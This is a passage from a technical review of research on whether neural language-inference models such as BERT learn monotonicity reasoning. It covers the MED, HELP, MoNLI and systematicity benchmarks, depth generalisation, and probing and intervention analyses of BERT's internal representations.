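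Training on HELP also left some errors uncorrected. On GLUE and FraCaS, every model got the same 68 problems wrong, with or without the extra training. In 44 of them, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the inference is invalid, as from "He is either in London or in Paris" to "He is in London". In another 13, the hypothesis adds words and the inference is valid. HELP already has about 21,000 problems of these kinds, so Yanaka and colleagues doubt that more data would help.

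### "Few" and the missing downward examples

There were 394 pairs that no model in the first MED experiment solved, and 148 of these were downward pairs with "few". One has the premise "Few of the books had typical or marginal readers" and the hypothesis "Few of the books had some typical readers". "Few" is downward in its second argument whether it means a small number or a small proportion, so the ambiguity that affects its first argument does not explain this failure.

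Yanaka and colleagues changed "few" to "a few" in these pairs, which makes the context upward, and in another version deleted "few". BERT gave the same answers to both versions as to the original pairs. Yanaka and colleagues conclude that BERT does not understand the difference between "few" and "a few". The test shows why BERT got these 148 pairs wrong, but BERT might have distinguished the two expressions in pairs that it got right.

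They also looked for downward inferences in MultiNLI's training data, which has about 392,000 pairs, and found 77. In one, the premise is "No racin' on the Range" and the hypothesis is "No horse racing is allowed on the Range". About 1,700 pairs have "no" or "never" in both sentences, but most of them are not downward inferences. The count of 77 may be too low if the search covered only "no" and "never", since "every" and "if" also create downward positions. Even ten times as many would be only about one pair in 500, so a model trained on MultiNLI has had very little chance to learn the pattern.

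Yanaka and colleagues suggest that the shortage has a pragmatic cause, since people rarely draw such inferences unless the context makes the added phrase relevant. For example, "I saw a dog" entails "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes", but nobody would think of that inference without a reason to mention the cat. This is an upward inference, because adding "or" makes a phrase broader, but the explanation also works for downward inferences. Someone who knows that no cats ran has little reason to make the longer and weaker statement that no small cats ran. The workers who wrote MultiNLI's hypotheses could write whatever came to mind, so they probably seldom wrote such sentences.

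### Systems that are given the rules

A system that did not have to learn monotonicity from examples scored far higher on MED. *NeuralLog* (Chen, Gao and Moss, 2021) treats inference as a search for a path from the premise to the hypothesis. The system marks polarity with the program Udep2Mono, then edits the premise step by step, replacing words and inserting or deleting modifiers as the polarity allows. It takes the inserted modifiers from the hypothesis, so the search mostly checks whether each difference between the two sentences is allowed. One neural network ranks the edited sentences by their similarity to the hypothesis, and another recognises paraphrases such as "down the road" and "along a roadway". If the search reaches the hypothesis, the system answers "entailment".

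NeuralLog scored 91.4% on upward pairs, 93.9% on downward pairs and 93.4% overall, almost 22 points above BERT trained with HELP. But MED's crowd labels came from a program that marked polarity, ccg2mono, and a rule for which replacements each polarity allows. NeuralLog follows the same rule instead of learning it from examples. Chen and Gao also based its polarity marker, Udep2Mono, partly on ccg2mono, which inspired their design and whose output they used to extend their list of quantifiers. NeuralLog's high score therefore partly reflects agreement between two implementations of the same theory.

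The agreement is only partly circular, however. The two programs use different kinds of parse tree, and Udep2Mono marked all the important words correctly in 89.2% of the 56 hand-marked sentences, against 50% for ccg2mono. Human validators had also approved the crowd pairs that survived the filter, and the labels of the 1,314 expert items did not come from ccg2mono. A separate score on those items would be a cleaner test, but Chen and colleagues do not give one. They report that NeuralLog scored 90.3% on SICK, which has human labels, against 86.7% for BERT. Without its monotonicity rules, NeuralLog's score fell to 74.7%, so the rules are useful outside MED.

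NeuralLog's score also shows that MED can largely be solved with a parser, a dictionary and a short list of rules, so noisy labels can't be the main reason for neural models' low scores. A neural network might still be able to learn the rules. BERT's low score doesn't rule this out, because its MultiNLI training didn't include the rules and had very few examples from which to infer them.

Two other systems were given part of the solution. One is Chen's tree-structured network, which gets a parse tree but no polarity marks. Without the fragments, it scored 75.7% overall, 81.4% on upward pairs and 74.5% on downward pairs, after training on HELP and only a fifth of MultiNLI. BERT, which gets no tree, had reached 71.6% after training on HELP and all of MultiNLI. Chen credits the tree, and a version with an ordinary LSTM in its place scored 58.6%. But his paper gives the same four scores for this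 version and for the full network trained on MultiNLI alone, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference*, took polarity from a parser and trained a network based on GPT-2 to predict how each phrase in the hypothesis relates to the premise, for example whether it is broader or narrower. Fixed rules then adjust each relation for polarity and combine the results into a label. The system was trained only on SNLI and scored 66.7% on MED, against 45.9% for BERT and 44.8% for GPT-2 with the same training data.

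Much of the gain came from the training data, in which Feng and colleagues swapped premise and hypothesis in SNLI's entailment pairs so that the network could learn what a narrower phrase looks like. Without the swap, the system scored 54.7%. The system took its polarity marks from the NatLog program in Stanford's CoreNLP toolkit, which marked all the important words correctly in only 28.6% of Chen and Gao's 56 sentences, so a better marker might have raised the score.

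Programs that translate sentences into logical formulas also improve as their developers add rules. *Logical Inferences with Comparatives and Generalized Quantifiers* (2020) describes a theorem-proving system that could not yet handle downward quantifiers such as "less than" in MED. Its successor, described in *Combining Event Semantics and Degree Semantics for Natural Language Inference* (2020), solved two items that the neural models missed, one with "few" and one with "exactly 12".

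### Dutch and other languages

Wijnholds had a native speaker translate MED's 5,241 different sentences into Dutch and kept the English labels, reasoning that these follow from monotonicity. He trained two Dutch transformers, BERTje and RobBERT, and a multilingual version of BERT on a Dutch translation of SICK.

| Model | Dutch SICK | Dutch MED | Upward | Downward | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
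| BERTje | 87.4% | 47.6% | 64.8% | 38.7% | 39.5% |
| RobBERT | 85.8% | 46.1% | 61.1% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Multilingual BERT | 71.4% | 49.7% | 65.6% | 36.7% | 97.6% |

Like the English models, the two Dutch models score better on upward pairs than on downward ones, and their overall score is near 50%. Wijnholds attributes the downward failures partly to negation. In the Dutch SICK training data, only 1.3% of the entailments contain a negation word, compared with 31.9% of the non-entailments, so a model can learn that negation rules out entailment. But most of MED's entailments contain negation.

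The multilingual model has the highest score on MED and the lowest on SICK, but it had probably learned almost nothing. Its MED scores are within 0.2 points of those of a model that always answers "non-entailment", which would score 65.5% on upward pairs, 36.6% on downward pairs and 49.6% overall. All the models score close to chance on MED, so their ranking means little.

In other languages, monotonicity items mostly appear as part of broader tests. According to the *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025), they appear in all the diagnostic sets it covers, including GLUE, the Arabic ALUE and the Chinese CLUE. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) uses monotonicity to balance the labels in its dataset. The first version had 559 "yes" items and only 104 "unknown" ones, and replacing a phrase in the wrong direction is an easy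 way to create more "unknown" items. Following MED, it varies noun phrases with modifiers and relative clauses (for example, "person with a red hat" is narrower than "person") and keeps only the examples that sound natural.

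## Systematicity splits: new combinations and deeper nesting

When a model fails on MED, nobody can say exactly which combinations of operator and replacement its training data contained, because crowdworkers wrote MultiNLI freely and HELP's sentences come from a corpus. In *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* (2020), Yanaka and colleagues removed this uncertainty by generating every pair from a grammar, training models on chosen patterns and testing them on the patterns they had held out. The words are ordinary English, unlike the invented words of the artificial languages, so a pretrained model can use what it already knows about them.

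### How the pairs are made

A premise consists of a quantifier, a noun and a verb, as in "Some dogs ran". A noun can take a relative clause, which adds another quantifier and noun. Depth is one more than the number of nested relative clauses, so "Some dogs ran" has depth 1, "Few lions that hurt at most three small dogs walked" has depth 2, and a premise with four relative clauses, each inside the last, has depth 5. Relative clauses can also split the clause they belong to, which soon makes the sentences hard to read, as in the depth 3 premise "Some elephant no rabbit which touched a few dogs hit rushed".

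The grammar has ten nouns, all of them animals, ten intransitive verbs and ten transitive ones. Its eight quantifiers have the same direction in both arguments, which excludes "every", "not every" and "most":

- upward: some, a few, at least three, more than three
- downward: no, few, at most three, less than three

A hypothesis comes from one of seven replacements.

| Replacement | Narrower phrase | Broader phrase |
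| --- | --- | --- |
| more general noun | dogs | animals |
| adjective | small dogs | dogs |
| prepositional phrase | dogs in the park | dogs |
| relative clause | dogs which ate dinner | dogs |
| adverb | ran quickly | ran |
| "or" | ran | ran or walked |
| "and" | ran and barked | ran |

Polarity and the kind of replacement together determine the label, entailment or non-entailment. The data are split evenly between the two labels and between the two directions. To check the labels, Yanaka and colleagues translated the sentences into logical formulas and ran the theorem prover Vampire, whose results matched the computed label every time. This tests the generator's label calculations but not whether the formulas capture the meaning of vague words. For example, they gave "few" a formula with the same form as the one for "no", which guaranteed that it would be downward monotone in both arguments.

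They limited the data to 320,000 pairs, 300,000 for training and 20,000 for testing. The limit can only affect nested sentences, because at depth 1 the published word lists give about 61,000 pairs (800 premises with 38 possible changes to each, counting both orders). Feng and colleagues reran the smallest depth-1 experiment on the original split, training on 3,270 pairs and testing on 9,112.

Yanaka and colleagues tested an LSTM, a tree-structured LSTM (TreeLSTM) that receives a parse of each sentence, and BERT. They ran each model five times.

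### New pairs of quantifier and replacement

Let D(Q, R) be the depth-1 pairs that combine a set of quantifiers Q with a set of replacements R. Yanaka and colleagues picked one quantifier q and one replacement r, and split the data like this:

- training set: D({q}, R) ∪ D(Q, {r})
- test set: D(Q∖{q}, R∖{r})

In training, the model sees one quantifier, q, with every replacement, and one replacement, r, with every quantifier. These make up 14 of the 56 combinations, and the other 42 are in the test. For example, if q is "some" and r is the change between "dogs" and "animals", the test combines the other quantifiers with the other replacements.

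| Premise | Entailed hypothesis | Set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some dogs ran | Some animals ran | training |
| Some small dogs ran | Some dogs ran | training |
| A few dogs ran | A few animals ran | training |
| No animals ran | No dogs ran | training |
| A few small dogs ran | A few dogs ran | test |
| No dogs ran | No small dogs ran | test |

The training pairs show that "no" reverses whatever "some" allows, and that "some" allows dropping "small". It follows that "no" allows adding it.

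With this minimal training set, the LSTM and the TreeLSTM scored about 50%, which is chance level, and BERT scored about 75%. Yanaka and colleagues then added one more upward and one more downward quantifier with all seven replacements. BERT's score on the remaining quantifiers rose to 100%. The LSTM and the TreeLSTM also improved as the training set grew, but never reached 100%.

Besides adding examples, the larger training set makes the task itself easier because it pairs both an upward and a downward quantifier with every replacement. The model can then sort each remaining quantifier by how it behaves with r and copy the answers from the matching example. In the minimal set, q covers only one direction, so the model has to work out the reversed answers for the other direction itself.

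The minimal set may also not determine some answers. If r changes the noun, as in the table, the examples show how seven of the quantifiers treat their first argument but not their second. They don't rule out that "no" has a different direction in each argument, as "every" does. Three of the six withheld replacements change the verb phrase, so a model that got every noun change right and guessed on the verb changes would score 75%. BERT's score may match this figure by coincidence. Yanaka and colleagues do not report the two kinds of change separately, and one description of the test places the changes in the subject, which would mean it contained no verb changes.

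### The same inference after an opening phrase

Yanaka and colleagues also altered the test sentences without introducing any new words. They put an adverb in front ("Slowly, several small dogs ran"), put a prepositional phrase in front ("Near the shore, ..."), or moved the change to the object ("Some tiger touched several small dogs"). All three models did much worse, and their performance fell further as the structure differed more from the training sentences. Yanaka and colleagues suggest that the models base their answers on the beginning of the sentences, where the quantifier appeared in every training pair.

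Their paper shows these scores only as graphs, but Feng and colleagues give figures for their rerun with the minimal training set.

| Model | Same structure | Opening adverb | Opening prepositional phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 69.2% | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| BERT with polarity marks | 65.4% | 51.4% | 52.7% |
| GPT-2 | 25.6% | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Feng and colleagues' hybrid | 95.1% | 61.0% | 61.5% |

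GPT-2 scored far below chance, so it had learned a pattern from the 14 training combinations that usually gave wrong answers on the other 42. The hybrid, which takes its polarity marks from a parser, came close to solving the task on sentences with the familiar structure.

Even so, adding an opening phrase lowered the hybrid's score by about 34 points, and giving BERT polarity marks did not prevent a drop either. A lower score on this test therefore doesn't have to mean that a model is handling polarity wrongly, since an unfamiliar opening can disturb other parts of the processing. The training pairs also contain no sentence that opens this way, so a model trained only on them would have no evidence that "Near the shore" leaves everything after it unchanged. BERT was pretrained on a large amount of English text, which gives it more evidence, so its fall to chance is more informative.

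### Quantifiers inside relative clauses

The next experiment withholds some quantifiers from nested sentences only. The models trained on all the depth-1 pairs, so they saw every quantifier with every replacement. They also trained on depth-2 pairs with one upward and one downward quantifier, then two of each, then three. The test used depth-2 inferences with quantifiers the models had so far seen only at depth 1, such as the one from "Several animals that chased several dogs ran" to "Several animals that chased several animals ran".

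BERT scored slightly above chance, and the other two networks scored at chance or below it. Adding more quantifiers at depth 2 helped none of them.

These scores are harder to explain away than the ones for opening phrases. The depth-1 pairs establish the direction of every quantifier, and the depth-2 pairs show all four ways of nesting two directions, including two downward quantifiers that cancel. A learner that stores a direction for each quantifier and combines directions by a rule would have everything it needs, which is close to what Geiger and colleagues require of a fair split. BERT could also handle depth 2, because it scored 100% there after training on all the quantifiers at that depth. What it learned about nesting "some" and "no" apparently did not carry over to other quantifiers.

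### Deeper nesting than in training

To test productivity, Yanaka and colleagues trained the models on all eight quantifiers at shallow nesting depths and tested them at greater ones. They used only the four replacements that change a noun. An earlier Japanese version, *ニューラルネットは自然言語推論の体系性を学習するか* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2020), adds that the nesting is always inside the subject, which keeps the task simpler.

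| Training depths | Test depth | BERT | LSTM | TreeLSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 44.1% | 34.1% | 48.1% |
| 1–2 | 3 | 75.2% | 75.4% | 86.4% |
| 1–2 | 4 | 55.0% | 57.7% | 58.6% |
| 1–2 | 5 | 49.9% | 45.8% | 48.4% |
| 1–3 | 4 | 77.9% | 59.7% | 68.0% |
| 1–3 | 5 | 53.5% | 55.1% | 49.6% |
| 1–4 | 5 | 89.1% | 64.2% | 69.5% |

After training on at least two depths, every model beat chance one level deeper than its training data, but all were close to guessing two levels deeper. Yanaka and colleagues conclude that none of the models is productive. Results also varied a lot between runs. BERT's standard deviation was 10 points at depth 3 after training on depths 1–2, and almost 20 points at depth 5 after training on depths 1–3, so an average near 50% can combine runs well above chance with runs well below it.

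BERT's score at one level deeper than its training data rose as the training covered more depths, from 44.1% to 75.2%, 77.9% and 89.1%. The other two networks' scores did not rise steadily. Yanaka and colleagues stopped at depth 5, so the results don't establish whether BERT would eventually have generalised to any depth or only a little further each time. BERT can represent the right answers at depth 5, because it scored 100% there after training on all five depths.

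The paper also splits some of these scores by direction. After training on depths 1–2, BERT got 80.5% of the upward pairs and 71.2% of the downward pairs right at depth 3. The depth-4 split is inconsistent with the overall score, because the upward and downward scores are both higher than it. Wrong direction tags may be the cause. One depth-4 example is tagged upward, but its changed noun is under three upward quantifiers and one downward quantifier, "less than three", so the noun is in a downward position.

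Deeper sentences in these data are also longer, averaging 4.6 words at depth 1, 9.0 at depth 2, 12.3 at depth 3 and 16.6 at depth 4. A model that had trouble only with sentences longer than those in training would get much the same scores.

### Adding MultiNLI

Yanaka and colleagues also mixed their generated pairs with MultiNLI to see whether a model could learn both. BERT trained on MultiNLI alone scored between 46% and 49% on the generated pairs at every depth. Adding pairs of depths 1–2 to its training data raised its accuracy on those depths to 100%, while its MultiNLI accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 84.4%. The same addition lowered the LSTM's MultiNLI accuracy from 64.7% to 39.7% and the TreeLSTM's from 70.4% to 63.0%. Richardson and colleagues had found the same contrast between BERT and older networks when they tested them on their fragments.

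Adding MultiNLI to the training data lowered BERT's scores on nested sentences. Its score at depth 3 dropped from 75.2% to 67.8%, and its score at depth 4, after training on depths 1–3, dropped from 77.9% to 70.9%. The new errors were often on pairs where the premise entails the hypothesis even though the hypothesis contains a phrase the premise lacks. MultiNLI encourages models to reject such pairs, and BERT seems to have reverted to rejecting them when sentences were nested more deeply than any it had learned.

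### Can deep sentences teach shallow ones?

The last experiment reverses the depth test by training each model on sentences of a single depth (3, 4 or 5) and testing it on shallower ones. Yanaka and colleagues call this a test of localism, the idea that the meaning of a whole comes from the meanings of its immediate parts, so understanding the whole requires understanding the parts. All the models scored 100% at the depth they had trained on. BERT scored within one point of 50% at every shallower depth, as did the TreeLSTM in most cases. Yanaka and colleagues conclude that the models don't interpret the constituents locally.

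That conclusion assumes that the deep sentences contain enough information to settle the shallow ones. In every example that the paper gives of its generated nested pairs, the changed noun is the innermost one. If the rest of those pairs are like this, the noun's polarity at depth 3 depends on three quantifiers, an outer, a middle and an inner one. Write + for an upward quantifier and − for a downward one, and the polarity is the product of the three signs. Now consider this rule:

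*If the middle and inner quantifiers have the same direction, the noun has the direction of the outer quantifier. Otherwise, it has the opposite direction.*

Two equal signs multiply to + and two different signs to −, so the rule gives the right answer for every depth-3 sentence. "Some dogs ran" has no middle or inner quantifier, so "otherwise" applies, and the rule treats "dogs" as a downward position. It gets every depth-1 pair wrong. A model with a perfect score on the depth-3 data could have learned this rule, the correct one, or one that gives no useful answer when two quantifiers are missing.

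A learner would settle on the correct rule only if it also assumed that a quantifier has the same direction wherever it appears. Even with this assumption, it could get every direction backwards. Training data at depth 3 would reveal the error, because three reversals give the wrong answer, but data at depth 2 would not, because two reversals cancel. A learner that took "some" to be downward and "no" to be upward would score 100% at depth 2 and 0% at depth 1.

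There are signs that this happened. BERT trained only on depth 2 scored 36.4% at depth 1, 47.6% at depth 3, 61.7% at depth 4 and 42.6% at depth 5. A model that learned the directions backwards should do worse at odd depths and better at even ones, as BERT did, and the LSTM's scores follow the same pattern. The evidence is weak because the standard deviations are as large as 17 points, but it would fit a model that learned the backwards version in some of its five runs.

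The chance scores on shallow sentences therefore show that the models didn't start out assuming that "some" means the same in a short sentence as in a long one. They are not evidence that the models failed to use something their training had taught them. A learner that composes meanings step by step would make that assumption from the start, so training at depth 3 alone would have been enough. Geiger and colleagues avoid the difficulty by giving the learner the relation between every pair of corresponding phrases, whereas the models here got only the final label. If the depth-3 data did include changes to the outermost noun, those pairs showed the outer quantifier's effect by itself, and the failure at depth 1 is stronger evidence that the models didn't use what they were taught.

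### Asking for the formula

In *SyGNS*, Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021) had models translate each sentence into a logical formula, because a label of entailment or non-entailment reveals little about where a model went wrong. They trained a transformer and a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) from scratch, since they could not have told what a pretrained model had learned from their training data. As in the 2020 design, the training set contains all the quantifiers without modifiers, and one quantifier with every adjective, adverb and connective.

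When that quantifier was "one", the transformer translated 99.9% of the test sentences with "a" exactly right, compared with 18.1% of those with "two" or "three" and 8.3% of those with "all" or "every". When the training data included "one", "two" and "every" with all modifiers, it was almost perfect on "a", "three" and "all". BERT behaved the same way with its added quantifiers, copying the pattern from a fully demonstrated example to similar words.

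Accuracy depended heavily on the form of the answer. In ordinary first-order logic, "all small cats" needs an implication and "two small cats" does not. SyGNS also has a variable-free notation in which the two phrases differ only in the first word. Trained with "two" as the demonstrated quantifier, the transformer got none of the "all" and "every" sentences right in first-order logic and 90.9% right in the variable-free notation. Both notations express the same meaning, so much of what the test measures is similarity between outputs.

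Yanaka and colleagues also read the polarity of each word off the models' formulas. For sentences with "all" or "every", the transformer scored 94.9% on upward words and 73.4% on downward ones. For "Every wild cat escaped and ran", the transformer put "wild" on the wrong side of the implication. Its formula means that every cat is wild, escaped and ran, so "wild" is in an upward position instead of a downward one. An NLI test would show only that the label was wrong.

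Deeper nesting was harder still. The table gives the share of formulas that the transformer got exactly right under two training conditions. In the first, its training data contained no sentence with more than one relative clause. In the second, the data also included about 2,000 sentences at each depth with "one", "two" and "every", and the test used "a", "three" and "all".

| Relative clauses | No deeper sentences in training | Some quantifiers shown at every depth |
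| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | 96.6% |
| 2 | 0.61% | 76.3% |
| 3 | 0.11% | 24.9% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 4.4% |

The near-zero scores are not directly comparable with BERT's 75.2% at depth 3 (two relative clauses), because guessing gives 50% on a two-label task and practically nothing on a formula, and a single wrong symbol makes the whole formula wrong. The scores in the last column are more informative, because the models had seen every depth and still failed to apply a pattern learned with "every" to "all" once the sentence had three clauses.

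Later benchmarks also test models on new combinations of known parts. *SETI* (Fu and Frank, 2023) does this for pretrained models with three NLI tasks. SLOG, an extension of the COGS benchmark, requires models to output a formula, and six of its 17 categories test recursion depth, according to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026).

### What limits transformers at greater depth

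Work from 2025 and 2026 has studied nesting in simpler settings, mostly Boolean expressions, where researchers can vary depth and length separately. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2025) trained GPT-2 on expressions with at most five operators. On expressions with seven operators, its accuracy was 70% at depth 4, 57% at depth 5, 54% at depth 6 and 48% at depth 7, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy correlated with depth at −0.92 and with length at −0.21, and the paper concludes that depth is by far the greater obstacle.

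However, length matters more than that correlation suggests. At depth 5, which training covered, accuracy fell from 98% with five operators to 57% with seven, then stayed roughly level as expressions got longer. A sudden drop followed by a plateau produces a weak correlation. Length could therefore explain some of the fall in accuracy in the 2020 experiments.

A nesting count is also informative only if the levels it counts are equally hard. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026), a transformer's accuracy fell from 98% to 0% as nesting increased, but the required outputs also got longer. With input length held at six symbols, its accuracy rose from 58% to 99% as nesting went from 3 to 6, because the more nested inputs involved more plain joining of sequences and fewer functions to apply.

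He attributes the failure to the fixed number of layers in a transformer, since each layer can resolve only one level. If so, a model with more layers should reach greater depths, but He's 4-layer and 8-layer models differed by less than one point at every depth. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports the same for nested plans. In models with 2 to 12 layers, the depth that a model could resolve in one go depended on the depth of its training plans, not on the number of layers. A small transformer in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) handled flat inputs 1,000 symbols long but failed on two nested brackets. After training on deeper examples, it reached depth 7 but lost its ability to handle long inputs.

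Theoretical results also suggest that transformers can do the task. Finding the polarity under nested quantifiers amounts to deciding whether a count is even or odd. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2026) proves that a transformer needs at least two layers for this, and that four are enough under realistic conditions. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) gives explicit weights for a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly to evaluate fully bracketed Boolean expressions of any depth. These results show that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training on shallow examples may never find them.

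Reusing layers also seems to help with learning. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), ordinary transformers struggled to combine facts they had never had to combine before and to follow longer chains of reasoning than in training. Versions that loop through the same layers managed both. More loops at test time allowed longer chains, up to a point where extra loops made the answers worse. The advantage is smaller on nested logic. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Hung-Hsuan Chen, 2026) found that a looped transformer came within two points of ordinary ones with at least four times as many parameters, so looping saved size but did not improve accuracy. Splitting the problem up also works. The pipeline from He repeatedly finds a part that it can solve and replaces it with its value, and it lost much less accuracy at greater depths. The nested-plan models also succeeded on deep plans when the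 researchers divided these into pieces no deeper than the training plans.

Large language models learn from far more text, but those of early 2025 still had trouble with nested clauses. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash about sentences like "The cat that the dog chased meowed", with one to six nested clauses. Without a reasoning mode, accuracy fell from about 80% with one clause to between 24% and 52% with six. From three clauses on, the models did better when the sentence described something plausible, so they were partly relying on what cats and dogs usually do. Reasoning modes raised the scores. Plausibility doesn't help with the 2020 sentences, because a rabbit is no more likely than a fox to hit an elephant.

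Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, point out that the pretraining data for models of this kind may have included the withheld words and structures. An experimenter repeating the 2020 protocol can therefore no longer guarantee that a combination is new, which was only a mild problem with BERT. They settled for a looser test, giving the model ten worked examples in its prompt and then sentences with word combinations that the examples lack. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had to find which part of a sentence a negation applies to. It was right 76.0% of the time when it had to copy that part out, 32.6% when it had to name the last word, and never when it had to mark each word with a 0 or a 1.

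## MoNLI: negation, retraining and a look inside the model

BERT's errors on the systematicity splits could have come from the sentence structure, a quantifier, the replacement or the way these combine. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) limited monotonicity to one operator, "not", and one changed noun. A three-step program can solve this task, so they could look inside BERT for the same steps.

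### Pairs that differ in one noun

Geiger and colleagues' dataset, MoNLI (Monotonicity NLI), has 2,678 pairs. They picked sentences at random from SNLI's training data, chose a noun in each and looked up its hypernyms (broader terms) and hyponyms (narrower terms) in WordNet. They used a replacement only if it also occurred in SNLI's training data and gave a grammatical, sensible sentence. They did this by hand and corrected any mistakes in the original sentences.

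Every replacement produces two pairs, one in each order, with opposite labels:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three children are not holding plants | The three children are not holding flowers | entailment |
| The three children are not holding flowers | The three children are not holding plants | neutral |

Without "not", the labels swap. The changed noun is under "not" in 1,202 pairs and under no downward operator in the other 1,476. The sentences and nouns come from SNLI, so unfamiliar words or sentence structures are unlikely to explain why a model trained on SNLI fails.

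### Scores before and after retraining

Geiger and colleagues trained four models on SNLI and tested them on MoNLI. They then retrained the models on some of the negated pairs and tested them on the rest.

| Model | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | SNLI after retraining | MoNLI with "not" after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of word vectors (CBoW) | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% | 65.9% | 95.5% |
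| Bidirectional LSTM | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% | 74.6% | 93.5% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% | 56.9% | 96.2% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.5% | 90.0% |

The labels are balanced, so guessing at random or always giving the same answer would score about 50%. BERT scored 2.2%, which means it distinguished the two kinds of pair almost perfectly but swapped their labels. Together with its 94.4% on pairs without "not", this suggests that BERT had learned that flowers are plants and treated the negated sentences as if "not" were absent.

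A model could also score very low by treating negation as a sign of contradiction. If it answered "contradiction" whenever it saw "not", it would score 0% if only exact matches counted, and 50% if contradiction and neutral counted as one answer. Geiger and colleagues don't break down the wrong answers by label. The results on MED make their interpretation more likely, because Yanaka and colleagues did merge the two labels, and BERT trained on MultiNLI still scored lower on downward pairs than it would have by never answering "entailment".

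SNLI has almost no examples that would teach a model that "not" reverses an inference. Geiger and colleagues counted only 38 with negation in both sentences, about one in 15,000. When they added MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such pairs, to the training data, the results barely changed. Most of those pairs are probably not downward inferences, since Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in MultiNLI.

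### What the retrained score rests on

Geiger and colleagues split the negated pairs into 1,002 for training and 200 for testing, with different nouns in each set, because a random split would have let a model pass by memorising the right label for each pair of nouns. They then retrained the models by lossless inoculation. BERT's score on new nouns rose from 2.2% to 90.0%, and its SNLI accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. The other models did better on the new nouns but lost between 7 and 31 points on SNLI.

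The test set's 200 examples are built on only six nouns: "dog" (88 examples), "building" (64), "ball" (28), "car" (12), "mammal" (4) and "animal" (4). "Dog" and "building" account for about three quarters of the examples, so the 90.0% mostly measures how BERT handles kinds of dogs and buildings. BERT's 20 errors could all involve a single noun.

A model can also do well on the test while ignoring "not", because every pair in the retraining and test sets contains it and the rule "answer entailment if the hypothesis has the narrower noun" is always right. Geiger and colleagues also trained ESIM and BERT on the negated pairs without any SNLI training, and the models scored 98.0% and 96.7%. Neither model had been trained on a labelled pair without "not", so neither could have learned that the word reverses the direction of entailment. The CBoW model, which ignores word order, scored 95.5%.

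BERT's SNLI accuracy is better evidence that its new rule depends on "not". A model that started treating every context as downward should get many ordinary SNLI pairs wrong. This may be what happened to ESIM, whose SNLI accuracy fell from 87.9% to 56.9%. A score on the MoNLI pairs without "not" after retraining would have tested this directly, but Geiger and colleagues don't report one.

The models' knowledge of how words are related came from pretraining. Without pretrained word vectors, ESIM scored 35.5% on the new nouns, and BERT without pretraining scored 62.3%. Geiger and colleagues take BERT's above-chance score as a sign that the data contains some statistical regularities. One possible regularity is that, under "not", the hypothesis is always entailed when its noun is the narrower one. A model might then guess the label from whether the hypothesis contains a specific word like "poodle"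 or a general one like "dog". A hypothesis-only baseline would show how often such guesses are right.

### The target algorithm and the probes

Geiger and colleagues themselves regard a high test score as weak evidence about how a model works. They therefore examined the retrained BERT for signs of this algorithm:

1. Find the relation between the two nouns, that is, which is broader, and store it.
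2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the relation.
3. Give the result as the relation between the sentences.

They searched 36 places in BERT where it might store the relation between the nouns. These were the vectors in each of BERT's 12 layers for the premise noun, the hypothesis noun and a special marker at the start of the input. BERT uses the marker's final vector to choose its answer.

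Geiger and colleagues began with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal vectors. They trained one set to predict the stored relation and another to predict the algorithm's final answer. Because a probe can succeed by memorising its training examples, they also trained probes on random labels and looked for places in the network where accuracy was high on the real labels and low on the random ones.

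The probes could recover the relation everywhere except in the marker's first two layers, and the final answer everywhere except in its first four layers. This is compatible with BERT storing the relation in the marker's third and fourth layers before it computes the answer. But the probes could recover the relation almost everywhere, so they do little to narrow down where BERT stores it. They also show only that a vector contains information, which BERT may not use.

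### Seven million swaps

To test whether BERT uses the information, Geiger and colleagues used interchange interventions, which Geiger and others later applied to the multiply quantified data. Suppose BERT correctly answers "entailment" for a negated pair in which "trees" becomes "elms". The researchers replace one of its internal vectors with the vector BERT produced at the same place for a pair in which "pugs" becomes "dogs". If that vector stores the relation between the nouns, BERT should now act as if the noun had become broader and answer "neutral". If the other pair had also replaced a noun with a narrower one, the answer should stay the same.

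Trying every combination of two examples at all 36 places would have taken almost 300 million swaps, so Geiger and colleagues tried a random sample at each place and chose the most promising place, the hypothesis noun's vector in the third layer. There they tried every combination, about 7 million swaps. Then they searched for groups of examples in which a swap between any two members had the predicted effect, and found separate groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps had randomised BERT's answers, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been below 10⁻⁸.

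This is a weak comparison, because examples with similar nouns have similar vectors, so their swaps tend to succeed or fail together. A swap that does nothing also counts as correct when both examples have the same relation. Geiger and colleagues guarded against this by looking for groups with swaps that changed the answer, and found many such swaps in each group.

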